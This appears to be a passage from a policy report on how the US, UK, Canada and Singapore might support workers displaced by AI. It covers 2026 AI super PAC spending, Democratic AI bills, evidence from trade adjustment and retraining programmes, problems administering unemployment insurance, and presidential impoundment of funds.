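Super PACs are political committees that can raise and spend unlimited sums as long as they do not coordinate with candidates. Super PACs focused on AI had spent $72.3 million on the 2026 elections by 6 November, according to Gage. Committees on the technology investors' side spent $27.9 million, and the safety and populist committees spent $44.4 million.

Leading the Future, the investors' main network, received $25 million each from Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz, and another $25 million from OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and his wife Anna. It lost all three competitive general-election races that Gage lists, including the Senate race in South Carolina. Nearly all its wins were in safe seats, and it finished with more than $20 million unspent.

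Public First, the network that Anthropic helped to fund, backed candidates of both parties. On Gage's list, all four of the Democrats it backed won, and four of the five Republicans lost. Party therefore predicted the result in eight of the nine races, as one would expect if the money made little difference in a Democratic year.

Two populist committees, Tomorrow Together and Guardrails Alliance, campaigned against candidates they considered too close to the industry. They claim to have won all eleven of their campaigns, but both targeted Senator Jon Husted of Ohio, so the eleven defeats involve only ten people. Nine of the ten were Republicans, whose party lost more than 40 House seats in that election. The tenth was Jimmy Gomez, a California Democrat, so a national swing to the Democrats cannot explain his defeat.

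The results do show that AI money could not save its preferred candidates in an unfavourable year. To estimate its effect on votes, researchers would have to compare these races with similar ones where the committees did not spend. Even a good comparison would miss part of the money's influence, because election results don't show when a member of Congress drops a tax proposal for fear of attack advertisements. Hashim expects members to be less afraid of the industry's committees after November. That is plausible, but Leading the Future says it is committed to several election cycles, and members can see how much money it has left.

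The three factions that spent heavily were fighting over rules, preemption and the industry's power. None of them made training or unemployment insurance its main cause, so a member of Congress who supports a worker programme can expect little campaign money for doing so.

### The Democratic agenda for 2027

AsiaOne reports that Democrats plan to introduce many bills on energy costs, independent testing and liability. Chuck Schumer, who is expected to lead the Senate, named protection from rising electricity bills as one of his priorities. These three subjects top the party's agenda, while individual members have made most of the proposals for workers.

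| Proposal | Sponsor or advocate | Type |
|---|---|---|
| Shield consumers from electricity costs tied to data centres | Schumer | Mainly a rule |
| Independent testing of advanced models | Trahan, Cantwell | Rule, with some security preparation |
| Liability when AI systems cause harm | Trahan | Rule |
| New agency to oversee AI | El-Sayed; Beyer and Jacobs | Rule |
| Ban on superintelligence | Sanders and Casar | Rule |
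| "New Deal-style public service jobs program" | Gallego | Worker preparation |
| Tax programme to protect workers | Casar and Jacobs | Worker preparation |
| AI Horizon Fund | Kelly | Worker preparation |
| Longer unemployment benefits | Wyden | Worker preparation |

Trahan writes that Americans want to know "if their job will still be there in five years", but she first wants a law on catastrophic risk. Her updated FRONTIER Act would place independent evaluators inside the largest AI companies and make developers report near misses. It would also let the government order corrections or pause a model. Money for federal testing staff would count as security preparation, while the rest of the bill is regulation.

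Hashim expects Congress to pass a bill in the first few months of 2027 that is stronger than the original FRONTIER Act and requires testing and approval of the most powerful models. Smith (2026), in *What the Blue Wave Means for AI Policy*, also thinks a federal standard is possible but does not expect the patchwork of state laws to disappear. In either case, the new Congress's first major AI law would probably not help displaced workers.

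Democrats disagree about AI policy, which leaves some room for worker bills. Irwin and colleagues report that one group wants to begin with popular, limited measures such as disclosure rules and protections for children, while others favour audits, export limits or taxes to support workers. A Democratic insider told them, "There is no plan. It's just various tribes warring in the dark." Irwin and colleagues also argue that voters will judge the party in 2028 by whether its AI policies changed their daily lives. If people had begun to lose jobs, a jobs programme could make a more visible difference to them than an audit of an AI company.

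Democrats can do some things without Trump. Committee chairs can issue subpoenas, and Casar wants AI executives to testify under oath. In October, Representative Zoe Lofgren and other senior House Democrats asked OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta, Google and SpaceX to report cases of AI tools acting in ways their designers did not intend. Chairs could also ask large employers about hiring and retraining without needing a new law, and the answers would provide evidence for a worker bill.

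Kelly, Wyden and the other sponsors will have to reintroduce their bills after 3 January. The two bills on layoff data are the most likely to reach 60 votes, because each has a Republican sponsor and neither needs a new tax. The president can block the larger bills until January 2029, but committees could still debate and amend them before then and get CBO estimates.

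## Carrying the programme out

Congress created Trade Adjustment Assistance in 1962 to help people who lost their jobs to imports. For more than six years, officials approved none of the 26 applications they received. Leibenluft (2026), in *Lessons from past trade adjustment policies to support displaced workers*, blames the law's strict wording, an even stricter reading by the commission in charge, and apparent neglect by the White House.

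A programme to help workers affected by AI could become law and then stall when agencies try to carry it out. Staff would need a legal test of eligibility they can apply, data on who meets it, money they are free to spend, computer systems that can pay those people, and colleges or employers able to train them.

### Trade adjustment from 1974 until it expired

In 1974 Congress loosened the eligibility test and gave officials 60 days to decide each case. They certified 1.3 million workers between 1975 and 1981. The Reagan administration, which wanted to end the programme, then judged claims more strictly. The approval rate fell from 81 per cent in 1980 to below 15 per cent in 1981 and 1982. Congress had reduced the payments but not repealed the programme, and much of the shrinkage therefore came from how officials handled applications.

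Even in better years, the programme did not reach most of the people it was meant to help. From 2004 to 2006 it covered about 130,000 workers a year, and fewer than 50,000 a year entered training. Leibenluft compares this with an estimate that Chinese competition eliminated as many as 2 million jobs in the early to mid-2000s. Turning workers away may also have hurt the president's party in the 2004 election. The political scientist Yotam Margalit found that job losses to foreign competition reduced the party's vote, and reduced it more where officials had denied help to a larger share of workers.

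New cases stopped in 2022 because the law had an expiry date. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Trade Adjustment Assistance for Workers*, the 2015 renewal brought back narrower rules from July 2021 and ended new certifications a year later. Congress had usually renewed the programme as part of a bargain over trade deals, and by 2022 it had no such bargain to make.

Workers kept applying after the programme ended. USW's *Trade Adjustment Assistance for Workers (TAA) Program Impacts of Program Termination* (2024) lists 995 undecided petitions covering 150,058 workers in December 2024. In May 2025 the Department of Labor shut down its online petition system. Petitions can still be sent by fax or email, but the department has no power to decide them. An expiry date can win votes for an AI programme, but it also lets a later Congress end the programme by not renewing it.

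### What retraining did for earnings

For the Labor Department's national evaluation, *Estimated Impacts for Participants in the Trade Adjustment Assistance (TAA) Program* (Schochet, D’Amico and colleagues, 2012) compared participants in 26 states with similar unemployed manufacturing workers from the same areas. Everyone in the study had lost a job in 2005 or 2006, and the researchers followed them for four years.

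Sixty-six per cent of participants took a course, against 27 per cent of the comparison group, and participants averaged 49 weeks in education, against 6. Yet in the fourth year they still earned about $3,300 less than the comparison group. Only 37 per cent of participants who had trained for an occupation were working in it. The share was above half for health care practitioners but about a third for office and administrative support. Leibenluft quotes the evaluators' estimate that the programme cost society $53,802 more per participant than it produced in benefits.

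Benjamin Hyman's *Can Displaced Labor Be Retrained?* (2018) reached a much more favourable result. The department assigned petitions to investigators almost at random, and some investigators approved far more petitions than others did in the same industry. Hyman could therefore compare similar workers who differed mainly in how lenient their investigator was.

Hyman followed about 300,000 workers through census records. Those who took up the aid gave up roughly $10,000 in income while they trained, but after ten years they had earned about $50,000 more than similar workers who did not retrain. A third of the gain came from higher wages and the rest from working more. Their yearly earnings advantage had disappeared by the tenth year. Two years of training and extended benefits cost about $50,000 a worker, and Hyman estimated the programme's annual return at between zero and 9.1 per cent, which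 he considers a lower bound.

Timing explains much of the difference between these two studies. A worker on a long course loses pay first and gains later, so four years may be too short to judge the training. Many of the trainees in the national evaluation also finished their courses during the recession that began in late 2007, and by then the comparison workers had often found jobs. Participants may also have had worse prospects from the start, in ways the researchers could not observe. When Schochet and colleagues compared them only with people who had used up their unemployment benefits, participation raised employment but had no effect on earnings.

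Hyman's estimate deserves more weight because his method deals better with hidden differences and ten years is a fairer test of a two-year course. But it applies to borderline cases, where the choice of investigator decided whether workers were approved. Workers whom every investigator would have approved might have gained more or less.

The federal government has also tested its general job training with a lottery. Mathematica's *Providing Public Workforce Services to Job Seekers* covers 28 local areas, where researchers randomly divided jobseekers into three groups between 2011 and 2013. The first group could get basic services (such as a room with computers and job listings), help from staff, and federally funded training. The second could get everything except the training, and the third could get only the basic services.

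The researchers found no significant gain in earnings from offering the training. But 50 per cent of the first group took a course within 30 months, as did 41 per cent of the second, who found other funding or paid for the course themselves. If training raised a person's earnings by $2,000 a year, nine extra trainees in every 100 people would raise the group's average by only $180, which ordinary variation in earnings could easily hide. The trial is therefore weak evidence against training, but good evidence that some federal money pays for courses people would have taken anyway.

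Help from staff had better results. The second group earned $7,100 more than the third over 30 months according to surveys, and $3,300 more over 36 months according to official records. On average, the second group had received only 27 more minutes of individual help, along with more workshops, skills assessments and support with expenses.

### Retraining people displaced by AI

*How Retrainable are AI-Exposed Workers?* (Hyman, Lahey and colleagues, 2025) gives more recent figures for workers in jobs that AI might take over. It compares people who took federally funded training between 2012 and 2024 with similar people who got only help with their job search. For workers from highly exposed occupations, the gain from training rose from about $1,000 a quarter before 2020 to $3,000 in 2022–2024. Most of the gain came from moving into less exposed work. Trainees who aimed for jobs that use AI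 heavily gained 29 per cent less than those who took more general training.

| Study | Who was compared | Effect on earnings |
|---|---|---|
| Schochet and colleagues | Trade programme participants and matched unemployed workers | $3,300 less in year four |
| Hyman | Workers with lenient and strict investigators | About $50,000 more over ten years |
| Mathematica, training | Random groups with and without federal training | No significant difference |
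| Mathematica, staff help | Random groups with and without staff help | $3,300 to $7,100 more over about three years |
| Hyman and colleagues | Trainees from exposed jobs and matched jobseekers | About $3,000 more a quarter, 2022–2024 |

These results favour helping people leave exposed occupations, but employers were unusually short of workers in 2022. If AI reduced hiring in many fields at once, trainees would have fewer jobs to move into. Their new skills could also become outdated faster. The trade-displaced workers in Hyman's study lost their advantage within ten years, and AI may change office jobs sooner than that. The studies also mostly cover people who had held a job before, so they provide little evidence about graduates who can't find a first job.

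The national evaluation also found that younger participants had caught up with their comparison group by the end, but older ones were still behind. Wage insurance has better evidence of helping workers like the 56-year-old billing clerk. Leibenluft describes a study by Hyman, Brian Kovak and Adam Leive that compared workers just above and just below the qualifying age of 50. Eligibility raised the chance of having a job by 8 to 17 per cent over two years and raised earnings by $18,000 over four years.

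Even a good course can run out of places. American nursing schools turned away more than 65,000 qualified applications in 2023, largely because they lacked teachers and clinical placements. Extra grants for students would lead schools to turn away even more applicants unless the schools also got money to expand.

### Unemployment insurance in 2020

At the start of March 2020, Americans were filing a little over 200,000 new claims for unemployment benefits a week. By the end of the month they were filing about 6 million. Federal money for running the state offices that handle these claims falls when unemployment is low, so the offices faced the surge with few staff and some very old software. New Jersey's governor appealed for volunteers who knew COBOL, a programming language from 1959.

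States' computers also limited what Congress could enact. Many legislators wanted to replace each worker's lost wages in full, but states could not quickly calculate a separate supplement for everyone, so Congress added a flat $600 a week to unemployment benefits. Most recipients could receive more than they had earned from their jobs. Under federal standards, states should make 87 per cent of first payments within two or three weeks, but in mid-2020 they made little more than half in that time.

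Congress also created a temporary benefit for self-employed people and others outside the normal system. States had no employer records to check these claims against, and until the end of the year applicants did not have to prove they had been working. Criminals filed claims on a large scale using stolen identities. Congress's auditors later estimated fraud across all the pandemic unemployment programmes at $100 billion to $135 billion, or 11 to 15 per cent of the benefits paid.

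Job losses from AI would probably overload state offices less. Suppose AI left 170,000 more Americans without work every month, or about 39,000 a week, the same rate as in the invented country used earlier to test triggers. If all of them claimed benefits, new claims would rise by about a fifth, not thirtyfold. But a slower rise in claims would not make new rules easier to carry out. Senator Wyden's jobseeker allowance would go to people with little work history, so states would again have few records to check. His minimum standards would require software changes in up to 53 separate state and territorial programmes.

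A benefit only for people displaced by AI would combine the faults of trade adjustment assistance and the pandemic scheme. If officials investigated every claim, most people would wait for payment, and if they accepted each applicant's word, fraud would be easy.

### Operation Warp Speed

Operation Warp Speed, which began in May 2020, had the much narrower task of getting vaccines against one virus developed, manufactured and delivered. Health and defence officials started with almost $10 billion. They backed six vaccines that used three technologies, in case some failed, and paid for manufacturing before the trials had finished. In July they agreed to buy 100 million doses from Pfizer and its partner BioNTech for $1.95 billion, but only if regulators authorised the vaccine, which they did on 11 December.

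The programme could rely on existing expertise. Scientists had studied coronaviruses for years, drug companies knew how to run trials, and regulators knew how to judge the results. The programme also did not require anyone to assess millions of individual claims.

Progress slowed when the work passed to state health departments, which had received little money for giving the injections. Officials had aimed to vaccinate 20 million people by the end of December 2020, but only about 2.8 million had received a first dose by the 30th.

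A government could try to buy retraining in the same way, by paying colleges only for graduates who find work in their new field. But if a course costs $10,000 per trainee and only 37 per cent find such work, the college would need about $27,000 for each one who does to break even. The college would also have a reason to turn away the applicants who most need help. Advance purchasing suits a product that either works or does not, and that a regulator can test before anyone pays.

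| Part of an AI programme | Closer to | Why |
|---|---|---|
| Longer unemployment benefits | Unemployment insurance in 2020 | The same state offices and computers would pay them |
| Wage insurance | Unemployment insurance in 2020 | Officials must compare old and new pay for every claimant |
| Retraining | Unemployment insurance in 2020 | Many providers, and no agreement on what works |
| Basic income | Neither | The Treasury would send nearly everyone the same sum |
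| Chips and power equipment | Warp Speed | Officials can order known products from known makers |
| Testing AI models | Warp Speed, in part | Few companies and a narrow question, but most of the experts work for the companies |
| Repairing software flaws | Both | A few specialists can find the flaws, but thousands of organisations must install the repairs |

The security parts are therefore generally closer to Warp Speed, while most help for workers would depend on institutions like those that struggled in 2020.

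### Technical knowledge in Congress and the agencies

Congress closed the Office of Technology Assessment, its source of technical advice, in 1995. The Republican majority elected in 1994 wanted to cut Congress's own spending, and critics complained that the office's reports duplicated other work and often arrived too late for a vote. The office had about 140 staff and cost about $22 million a year. A board with equal numbers from each party and each chamber oversaw it. In 1986 it had published *Technology and Structural Unemployment*, a report on finding new work for displaced adults.

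The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal programmes for Congress, has partly filled the gap. It opened a science and technology team in 2019. The team has since grown to more than 100 people, but it has to cover every technology, not just AI. In 2025 the House Appropriations Committee proposed cutting GAO's budget almost in half, though Congress eventually kept it level.

The agencies that would run a programme have lost many people. Federal employment in January 2026 was 327,000, or 10.9 per cent, below its October 2024 peak, according to the government's payroll survey. Roughly a fifth of the Labor Department's staff accepted offers to leave in 2025. In March of that year the administration closed 18F, a team of about 90 people who built software for other agencies. It also dismissed thousands of recent hires, who had the weakest job protection, and this made it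 harder to keep newly recruited AI specialists.

In December 2025 the administration announced a "Tech Force" of about 1,000 technologists, most on two-year terms. They could help agencies start new projects, but agencies would have to replace them four times during a ten-year programme.

The federal cuts matter more for new programmes than for existing benefits. State employees already process the claims and staff the job centres, but federal officials would have to write the rules, sign the contracts and commission the software for a new programme. States would need more people too. If one caseworker can look after 100 people at a time, helping a million displaced workers at once would take 10,000 caseworkers. AI could take over some of the paperwork, but the randomised trial suggests that individual help from staff is among the most useful things a job centre offers.

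### When a president withholds the money

The White House budget office releases an agency's appropriation in instalments, and can delay them or attach conditions. Agencies can also rewrite or cancel grants they have already awarded.

Under the Impoundment Control Act of 1974, the president can ask Congress to cancel spending and can hold the money for 45 days while it decides. If Congress does not agree, he has to release the money. GAO's *What is a “Pocket Rescission” and is It Legal?* describes a "pocket rescission", in which he makes the request so late in the fiscal year that the money expires before anyone can use it.

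On 25 September 2026, five days before the fiscal year ended, President Trump asked Congress to cancel $810 million for health, education and other programmes, according to Roll Call's *Trump's funding cancellation violates budget law, GAO says* (2026). The House was away until after the election (Freking, *Watchdog says Trump can't cancel more than $800M in spending*, 2026). The 45 days Congress has to consider such a request would have lasted until at least 9 November, 40 days after the money expired. The Government Accountability Office (GAO) concluded in *Impoundment Control Act of 1974* (2026) that the president may not withhold funds past their expiry, but its opinion does not release any money.

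Trump had used the same method on $4.9 billion of foreign aid a year earlier, and the Supreme Court declined to stop him. JURIST's *US Supreme Court lets Trump freeze $4 billion in foreign aid* (2025) reports that the justices thought the 1974 law probably prevented private groups from suing, and that they gave weight to the president's role in foreign affairs. They cautioned that this was not a final ruling. The Center on Budget and Policy Priorities' *Administration Again Illegally Impounds Federal Funds* points out that no court has upheld a pocket rescission on the merits. The 2026 cuts are domestic, so the foreign affairs argument should carry less weight in the lawsuit over them.

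Recent rulings on grants have been mixed:

- On 4 August 2026 a federal appeals court in Washington ruled that the Environmental Protection Agency had improperly ended a $20 billion clean-energy fund, according to Phillis (2026), in *Divided federal appeals court says Trump administration was wrong*. The agency had frozen the money early in 2025, and the court gave it more time to appeal.
- Three days later, an appeals court ruled that agencies cannot freeze grants en masse. But it also held that they cannot be forced to pay the grants out, as Guillén (2026), in *Appeals court blocks Trump’s mass freeze on Biden-era grants*, reports.
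- On 21 August the Washington appeals court lifted an order against a much wider freeze because the budget office had already withdrawn the memo behind it, according to Law360's *DC Circ. Voids Block On OMB Funding Freeze*.
- In September a judge found that the Environmental Protection Agency had no authority to end a $7 billion solar programme, according to Law360's *DC Judge Rules EPA Wrongly Nixed $7B Solar Program*.

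A college that wins such a case after eighteen months may already have dismissed its instructors and lost its students. Training grants are especially exposed because officials choose who gets them. Unemployment benefits are safer because the law entitles each eligible person to a payment and states send it out. Congress could protect other parts of an AI programme by distributing money to states through a fixed formula and keeping it available for several years, rather than letting it expire each September. Senator Kelly's fund would avoid the yearly vote, but officials could still delay awarding the money unless the law specified who got it.

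### Early signs of failure

An observer could spot many of these problems while there was still time to correct them.

| Warning sign | What happened before | Where to look |
|---|---|---|
| No guidelines a year after the law | A fund for communities hurt by the North American trade agreement took over three years to start paying out | The government's official journal of rules |
| Few or no approvals | None of the first 26 trade adjustment applications succeeded | The agency's published decisions |
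| A sudden fall in the approval rate | From 81 per cent to below 15 per cent after 1980 | The agency's yearly figures |
| Much of the year's money uncommitted by July | The 2026 cuts followed months of withholding, according to the Center on Budget and Policy Priorities | The budget office's instalment records and the federal spending database |
| First payments late | Little more than half on time in mid-2020, against a standard of 87 per cent | The Labor Department's monthly figures |
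| Eligible workers not in training | Fewer than 50,000 of 130,000 a year from 2004 to 2006 | The programme's annual reports |
| Trainees working outside their new field | Only 37 per cent worked in the occupation they trained for | Follow-up surveys of trainees |

Congress can see within a year whether guidelines are missing or money is uncommitted, early enough to hold hearings or rewrite the next appropriation. The effect on earnings takes much longer to measure. Four years may have been too short to judge trade adjustment assistance, so an AI programme that expires after five years could come up for renewal before anyone knew whether its training had worked.

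## Acting without a new federal law, and in other countries

Without a new federal law, the president can still redirect money Congress has already approved, and states can spend their own. Governments in the United Kingdom and Canada face neither a filibuster nor a presidential veto, so their AI programmes help show how much those two obstacles matter.

### What a president can do alone

On 23 April 2025 President Trump signed two executive orders on skills. One created a White House task force on AI education and required the Labor Department to expand apprenticeships in AI-related work. The other required officials to plan for at least a million new apprentices. Under his AI Action Plan of July 2025, the department was to set up a research hub on AI and jobs and use available discretionary money to retrain displaced workers. In August the department told states they could use existing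 federal grants to teach people to work with AI tools.

These measures redirected existing money without adding to it. The main training grants to states total about $3 billion a year. If states spent a tenth of that on AI courses, they could train 30,000 people at $10,000 each, but they would have $300 million less for other jobseekers. In 2025 the department also offered $30 million for training in several industries, including AI infrastructure, which would train 3,000 people at the same cost per person. The administration's budget request for fiscal year 2026 proposed merging the federal training programmes and cutting them by about $1.6 billion.

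Executive orders are also easy to undo. In October 2023 Joe Biden ordered the Labor Department to report on how agencies could support workers displaced by AI. Donald Trump revoked the order on his first day back in office.

A president can occasionally pay unemployed people without a new law. In August 2020, after the extra $600 a week in pandemic benefits had expired, Trump took up to $44 billion from the federal disaster fund to pay $300 a week instead. The money lasted about six weeks. He could do this because Congress had already filled the fund and the whole country was under a disaster declaration. A gradual fall in hiring would be hard to classify legally as a disaster.

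Trump has shown little interest in going further. In June 2026 a reporter asked him whether truck drivers could lose their jobs to AI. Boak reports that Trump replied, "Right now, they're not," and that he was counting on the construction of data centres and power plants to create work.

### What states can afford

Chris Lehane, OpenAI's head of global affairs, told Axios in April 2026 that the company was promoting its economic ideas in the states because they were more likely to succeed there. It was an election year, and he expected politicians to "move very quickly" once they saw what voters wanted. States also have fewer obstacles to passing a law. In most states, one party holds the governorship and both legislative chambers, and few states let a minority of senators block an ordinary bill.

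The states that pay for training have mostly done so on a small scale. In 2025 Mississippi gave colleges and universities $9.1 million to teach AI skills. Ohio refunds employers up to $2,000 for each short technology credential a worker earns. Under agreements California made in 2025, Google, Microsoft, Adobe and IBM supply AI courses to its schools and colleges at no cost to the state.

California also has an older scheme that other states could copy. Employers pay a tax of 0.1 per cent on the first $7,000 of each worker's wages, at most $7 a year, and the state spends the money on training that employers help to design. The same tax on the country's roughly 159 million payroll jobs would raise about $1.1 billion a year, enough to train 110,000 people at $10,000 each.

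A recession would make such programmes harder to keep. Every state except Vermont has some kind of balanced-budget rule, which generally stops it from borrowing to pay for day-to-day spending. If a state with a $40 billion budget loses 8 per cent of its revenue in a recession, or $3.2 billion, and has $2 billion in reserve, it must still find $1.2 billion from higher taxes or lower spending. Schools and health care take up most of the budget and have powerful defenders, so a new training scheme is easy to cut just as more people need it. The federal government can borrow in a recession, and in 2009 Congress sent states large sums partly to limit such cuts.

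Unemployment benefits are an exception, because a state whose unemployment fund runs out can borrow from the federal government. If the state takes more than about two years to repay, the federal tax on its employers rises by $21 a worker, and by another $21 each year until the debt is gone. In 2025, California still owed about $20 billion from the pandemic. A state could therefore keep paying benefits through a wave of AI layoffs, but its employers would be paying for those benefits years later.

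### RAISE US

Gina Raimondo and Eric Holcomb launched RAISE US in June 2026 with more than $500 million. Raimondo told Boak that she expected little from Congress on this issue any time soon. She wants the group's four partner states to test ideas that Congress could copy.

This strategy has some historical support. Wisconsin passed the first state unemployment insurance law in 1932, three years before Congress created the national system. Wisconsin's law gave Congress a model, though the national system passed mainly because of the Depression.

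How much RAISE US could do depends on how many people lose their jobs. Boston Consulting Group estimated in April 2026 that AI could eliminate as many as 25 million American jobs over five years. If AI causes 1 per cent of layoffs and dismissals, as assumed earlier, the total would be about 900,000 over five years. The table divides $500 million by each figure. The last column assumes that the partner states, which have about 5 per cent of the country's population, have the same share of its displaced workers.

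| Workers displaced over five years | Per worker, whole country | Per worker, partner states only |
|---|---|---|
| 25 million | $20 | $410 |
| 900,000 | $560 | $11,400 |

RAISE US could pay for a $10,000 course for every displaced worker in its four states if the lower estimate is right, but only 4 per cent of the cost of each worker's course if the higher one is. However, it plans pilot projects, and other states could still learn what to fund from a pilot with a few thousand people.

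Among RAISE US's partner states, Arkansas and Utah have Republican governors, and Connecticut and Maryland have Democratic ones. Its advisory board includes Paul Ryan, a former Republican Speaker of the House, and Liz Shuler, who leads the main American union federation. Such broad support should help a successful pilot spread. But the group's main partners include Amazon, Microsoft, Anthropic and the OpenAI Foundation, which have more reason to support training than new taxes. RAISE US is exploring changes to corporate taxes, and proposing one that cost its partners money would be good evidence of its independence.

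### The United Kingdom

A British government usually controls the House of Commons, so Parliament almost always passes its budget. The unelected House of Lords can delay a bill for no more than a month if it deals only with money. Labour won 411 of the 650 seats in the Commons in July 2024. Two years later Andy Burnham replaced Keir Starmer as Labour leader and prime minister without a general election.

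Starmer's government had announced several schemes related to AI, jobs and skills:

| Scheme | Sum | Main beneficiaries |
|---|---|---|
| TechFirst | £187 million | A million school pupils, plus students and local employers |
| Early Careers Jobs Alliance | £20 million at first | Young people starting work |
| AI adoption package | More than £200 million | Mainly businesses, with some training |
| Sovereign AI fund | £500 million | British AI start-ups |
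| AI hardware plan | £1.1 billion | British chip companies |

TechFirst and the jobs alliance total £207 million. The start-up fund and the hardware plan, both subsidies, total almost eight times as much.

The largest scheme by number of people is a programme of free online courses. The original target was to give 7.5 million workers essential AI skills by 2030 (*PM launches national skills drive to unlock opportunities for young people*). In January 2026 the government raised it to 10 million, nearly a third of the workforce. People had taken 1.7 million courses by April, up from one million in January, according to *Liz Kendall's speech at AI Adoption Summit* (Kendall, 2026), which she gave as technology secretary.

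That is about 230,000 courses a month, more than the just under 190,000 a month needed to reach 10 million by the start of 2030. But the government was counting courses, and one person can take several. According to its press release *Free AI training for all*, some take less than 20 minutes and teach tasks such as drafting text. These short courses may help an office worker use AI, but they will not prepare a displaced clerk for a different occupation.

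Other schemes offer more help to fewer people. TechLocal, a £27 million part of TechFirst, will help employers fill or create up to 1,000 technology jobs over four years. In north-west England, school leavers with few qualifications can take a free summer course in AI, and those who complete it get a guaranteed apprenticeship. The government also set up an AI and the Future of Work Unit to advise on when new policies should begin. The unit gives officials a reason to watch for job losses, but unlike an automatic trigger, it does not commit anyone to spending money.

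#### Burnham and the ten-year plan

In July 2026 Burnham broke up the science and technology department and moved its work into a larger business department. He also gave the AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, a seat in cabinet, as ITPro's *AI minister secures cabinet seat as DSIT merged with new business department* reports. Lionel Tarassenko, a member of the House of Lords, warned that such a reorganisation takes 12 months, "an eternity in AI", according to Computer Weekly's *House of Lords questions Andy Burnham’s AI plans*.

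On 30 November Burnham appeared before the Liaison Committee, which consists mainly of the chairs of other House of Commons committees. He called it "unbelievable how the salience of this issue has changed" during his four months in office (Freedman 2026, *What's Plan B?*). He admitted that he had needed persuading to appoint an AI minister to the cabinet, but said he was now "extremely relieved" to have done so.

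Burnham responded to this new attention mainly with proposals for keeping AI under control. *Today's AI debate with Andy Burnham* (Byrne, 2026) lists his four principles: human control at every level, openness about risks, independent checks on developers, and using AI for good. Burnham also told the committee that organisations had reported more AI-assisted cyberattacks in November than in the previous six months combined. He was answering a question about security, so we can infer little from his not mentioning jobs. Still, attention to AI rose quickly in Britain too without producing a large programme for workers.

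*The UK Is Dangerously Unprepared For AI* (Khan, 2026) reports that one of the attacks hit the Department for Work and Pensions and that the attackers probably used AI tools. The department pays benefits to unemployed people, so a serious attack during a wave of layoffs could stop those payments. Protecting its computers is therefore also part of preparing for job losses.

Liz Kendall, who had led the department that Burnham broke up, published *Prepare or decline* on the day of his appearance. Kendall (2026) wrote that Britain would succeed only if AI became a top government priority, and that "this has not been the case so far". She wanted an AI minister in every department, as there had been a Brexit minister in each when Britain left the European Union. She called AI's effect on jobs arguably more immediate and pressing than the existential risks that had dominated recent debate. She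 also asked readers to imagine British AI companies getting as much support as the £6 billion announced for shipbuilding, which would be a subsidy.

Kendall wanted AI to be central to the ten-year plan that Burnham had promised in his first speech as prime minister. On 5 November Burnham acknowledged that the plan might not appear in December (Lynch and Lloyd, 2026, *10-year plan will lay out ‘clear vision for Britain’, says Andy Burnham*), but six days later he said that it would (Taylor, Meakin-Durrant and Thompson, 2026, *Ten-year plan for Britain to be published before Christmas, Burnham says*). Freedman cites a report of a "last minute scramble" in early December to add AI policies to the plan.

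The government also lacks a plan for a future with far fewer jobs. Freedman notes that Alan Milburn's recent report on youth unemployment assumes there will be plenty of work. Yet in the summer the Government Office for Science had published a scenario for 2030 in which only half of the people replaced by AI find new jobs and entry-level recruitment collapses in many sectors. Freedman thinks youth unemployment could reach 30 to 40 per cent in that case. The scenario is a planning tool with no probability attached, but it describes a risk that Milburn's recommendations don't address.

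In *Acceleration is not a strategy*, a paper for the Institute for Public Policy Research, a progressive think tank, Powell and Jung (2026) found efforts to share AI's gains "lacking entirely". They also show that a government with a majority can leave its own proposals unfinished. Labour promised AI legislation in July 2024 but had delayed or dropped it by June 2025. The delay was the government's choice, since no opposition party could have blocked the bill in the Commons.

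### Canada

Mark Carney's Liberals won 169 of the 343 seats in Canada's House of Commons in April 2025, three short of a majority. The government still passed its first budget that November, by 170 votes to 168, after a few opposition members abstained. Defeat would probably have forced an election, which gave some opponents a reason to let the budget through. Members of the US Congress can reject a president's budget without triggering an early election.

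Carney launched a national strategy called AI for All in June 2026. Wealth Professional's *Carney launches Canada's AI for All strategy* lists four main sums, in Canadian dollars:

- $500 million for a fund that buys stakes in Canadian AI companies
- $500 million to help small and medium-sized businesses finance AI tools
- $700 million to widen businesses' access to computing power
- $50 million to track AI risks and evaluate models

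About 97 per cent of this $1.75 billion would help companies build or use AI, and the other 3 per cent would pay for security preparation. None of the four sums is specifically for displaced workers, but they are not a full budget, and Canada also pays for training through other programmes.

The government expects the strategy to create 250,000 jobs over five years. In January, Signal49 Research, a Canadian research organisation, forecast that AI and automation might at first eliminate 550,000 jobs by 2030. If both figures were right, Canada would have 300,000 fewer jobs at first. Officials did not contest the forecast and said they would monitor displacement. The AI minister, Evan Solomon, called the plan a "pro-worker job strategy", but its main target is to raise the share of businesses using AI from 12 to 60 per cent by 2034, which could also speed up the job losses.

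Canada is better prepared for layoffs than the strategy alone suggests, because its national unemployment insurance adjusts automatically to regional unemployment, without a vote in Parliament. A worker needs 700 hours of insured work to qualify where unemployment is 6 per cent or lower, but only 420 where it is above 13 per cent. Benefits last from 14 to 45 weeks, and longer where unemployment is higher. But a graduate who has never had a job has no insured hours, so this system has the same gap as the American one.

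### Singapore's training allowance

Singapore has had a national retraining system, SkillsFuture, since 2015. In 2024 it gave every citizen aged 40 or over S$4,000 to spend on approved courses. Since 2025, people in that age group who study full-time on selected courses can also receive half of their previous income, up to S$3,000 a month, for up to two years. This partly replaces the income they lose while studying, which is one of the main costs of retraining.

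A separate scheme in Singapore, which began in April 2025, pays up to S$6,000 over six months to lower- and middle-income people who lose their jobs and actively look for work. Other countries could copy this allowance more easily than Singapore's political continuity. The same party has governed since 1959, so officials can plan courses and allowances years ahead.

### What a parliamentary majority changes

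The table lists the main American obstacles and whether they also exist in Britain and Canada.

| Obstacle in the United States | United Kingdom | Canada |
|---|---|---|
| 60 votes to end debate in the Senate | No | No |
| Veto by a president from another party | No | No |
| President withholds money that legislators approved | Very unlikely, since ministers propose the spending | Very unlikely, for the same reason |
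| More than 50 separate offices pay unemployment benefits | No, one main national system | No, one national system |
| Attention goes to other AI issues | Yes, mainly safety and growth | Yes, mainly growth |
| Little agreement on which measures would work | Yes | Yes |
| Large programmes need higher taxes or more borrowing | Yes | Yes |

National benefit systems can make support much easier to deliver. In Britain, a graduate who has never worked can usually claim Universal Credit, the main benefit for people on low incomes, because it doesn't depend on past employment. It pays a single person under 25 only about £340 a month, but the government could raise that amount across the country at once.

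In March 2020 the British government announced that it would pay most of the wages of workers whose employers had no work for them. The scheme opened a month later, using payroll records that employers already sent to the tax authority. It eventually supported 11.7 million jobs and cost about £70 billion. American states, by contrast, could not quickly calculate a separate supplement for each unemployed worker.

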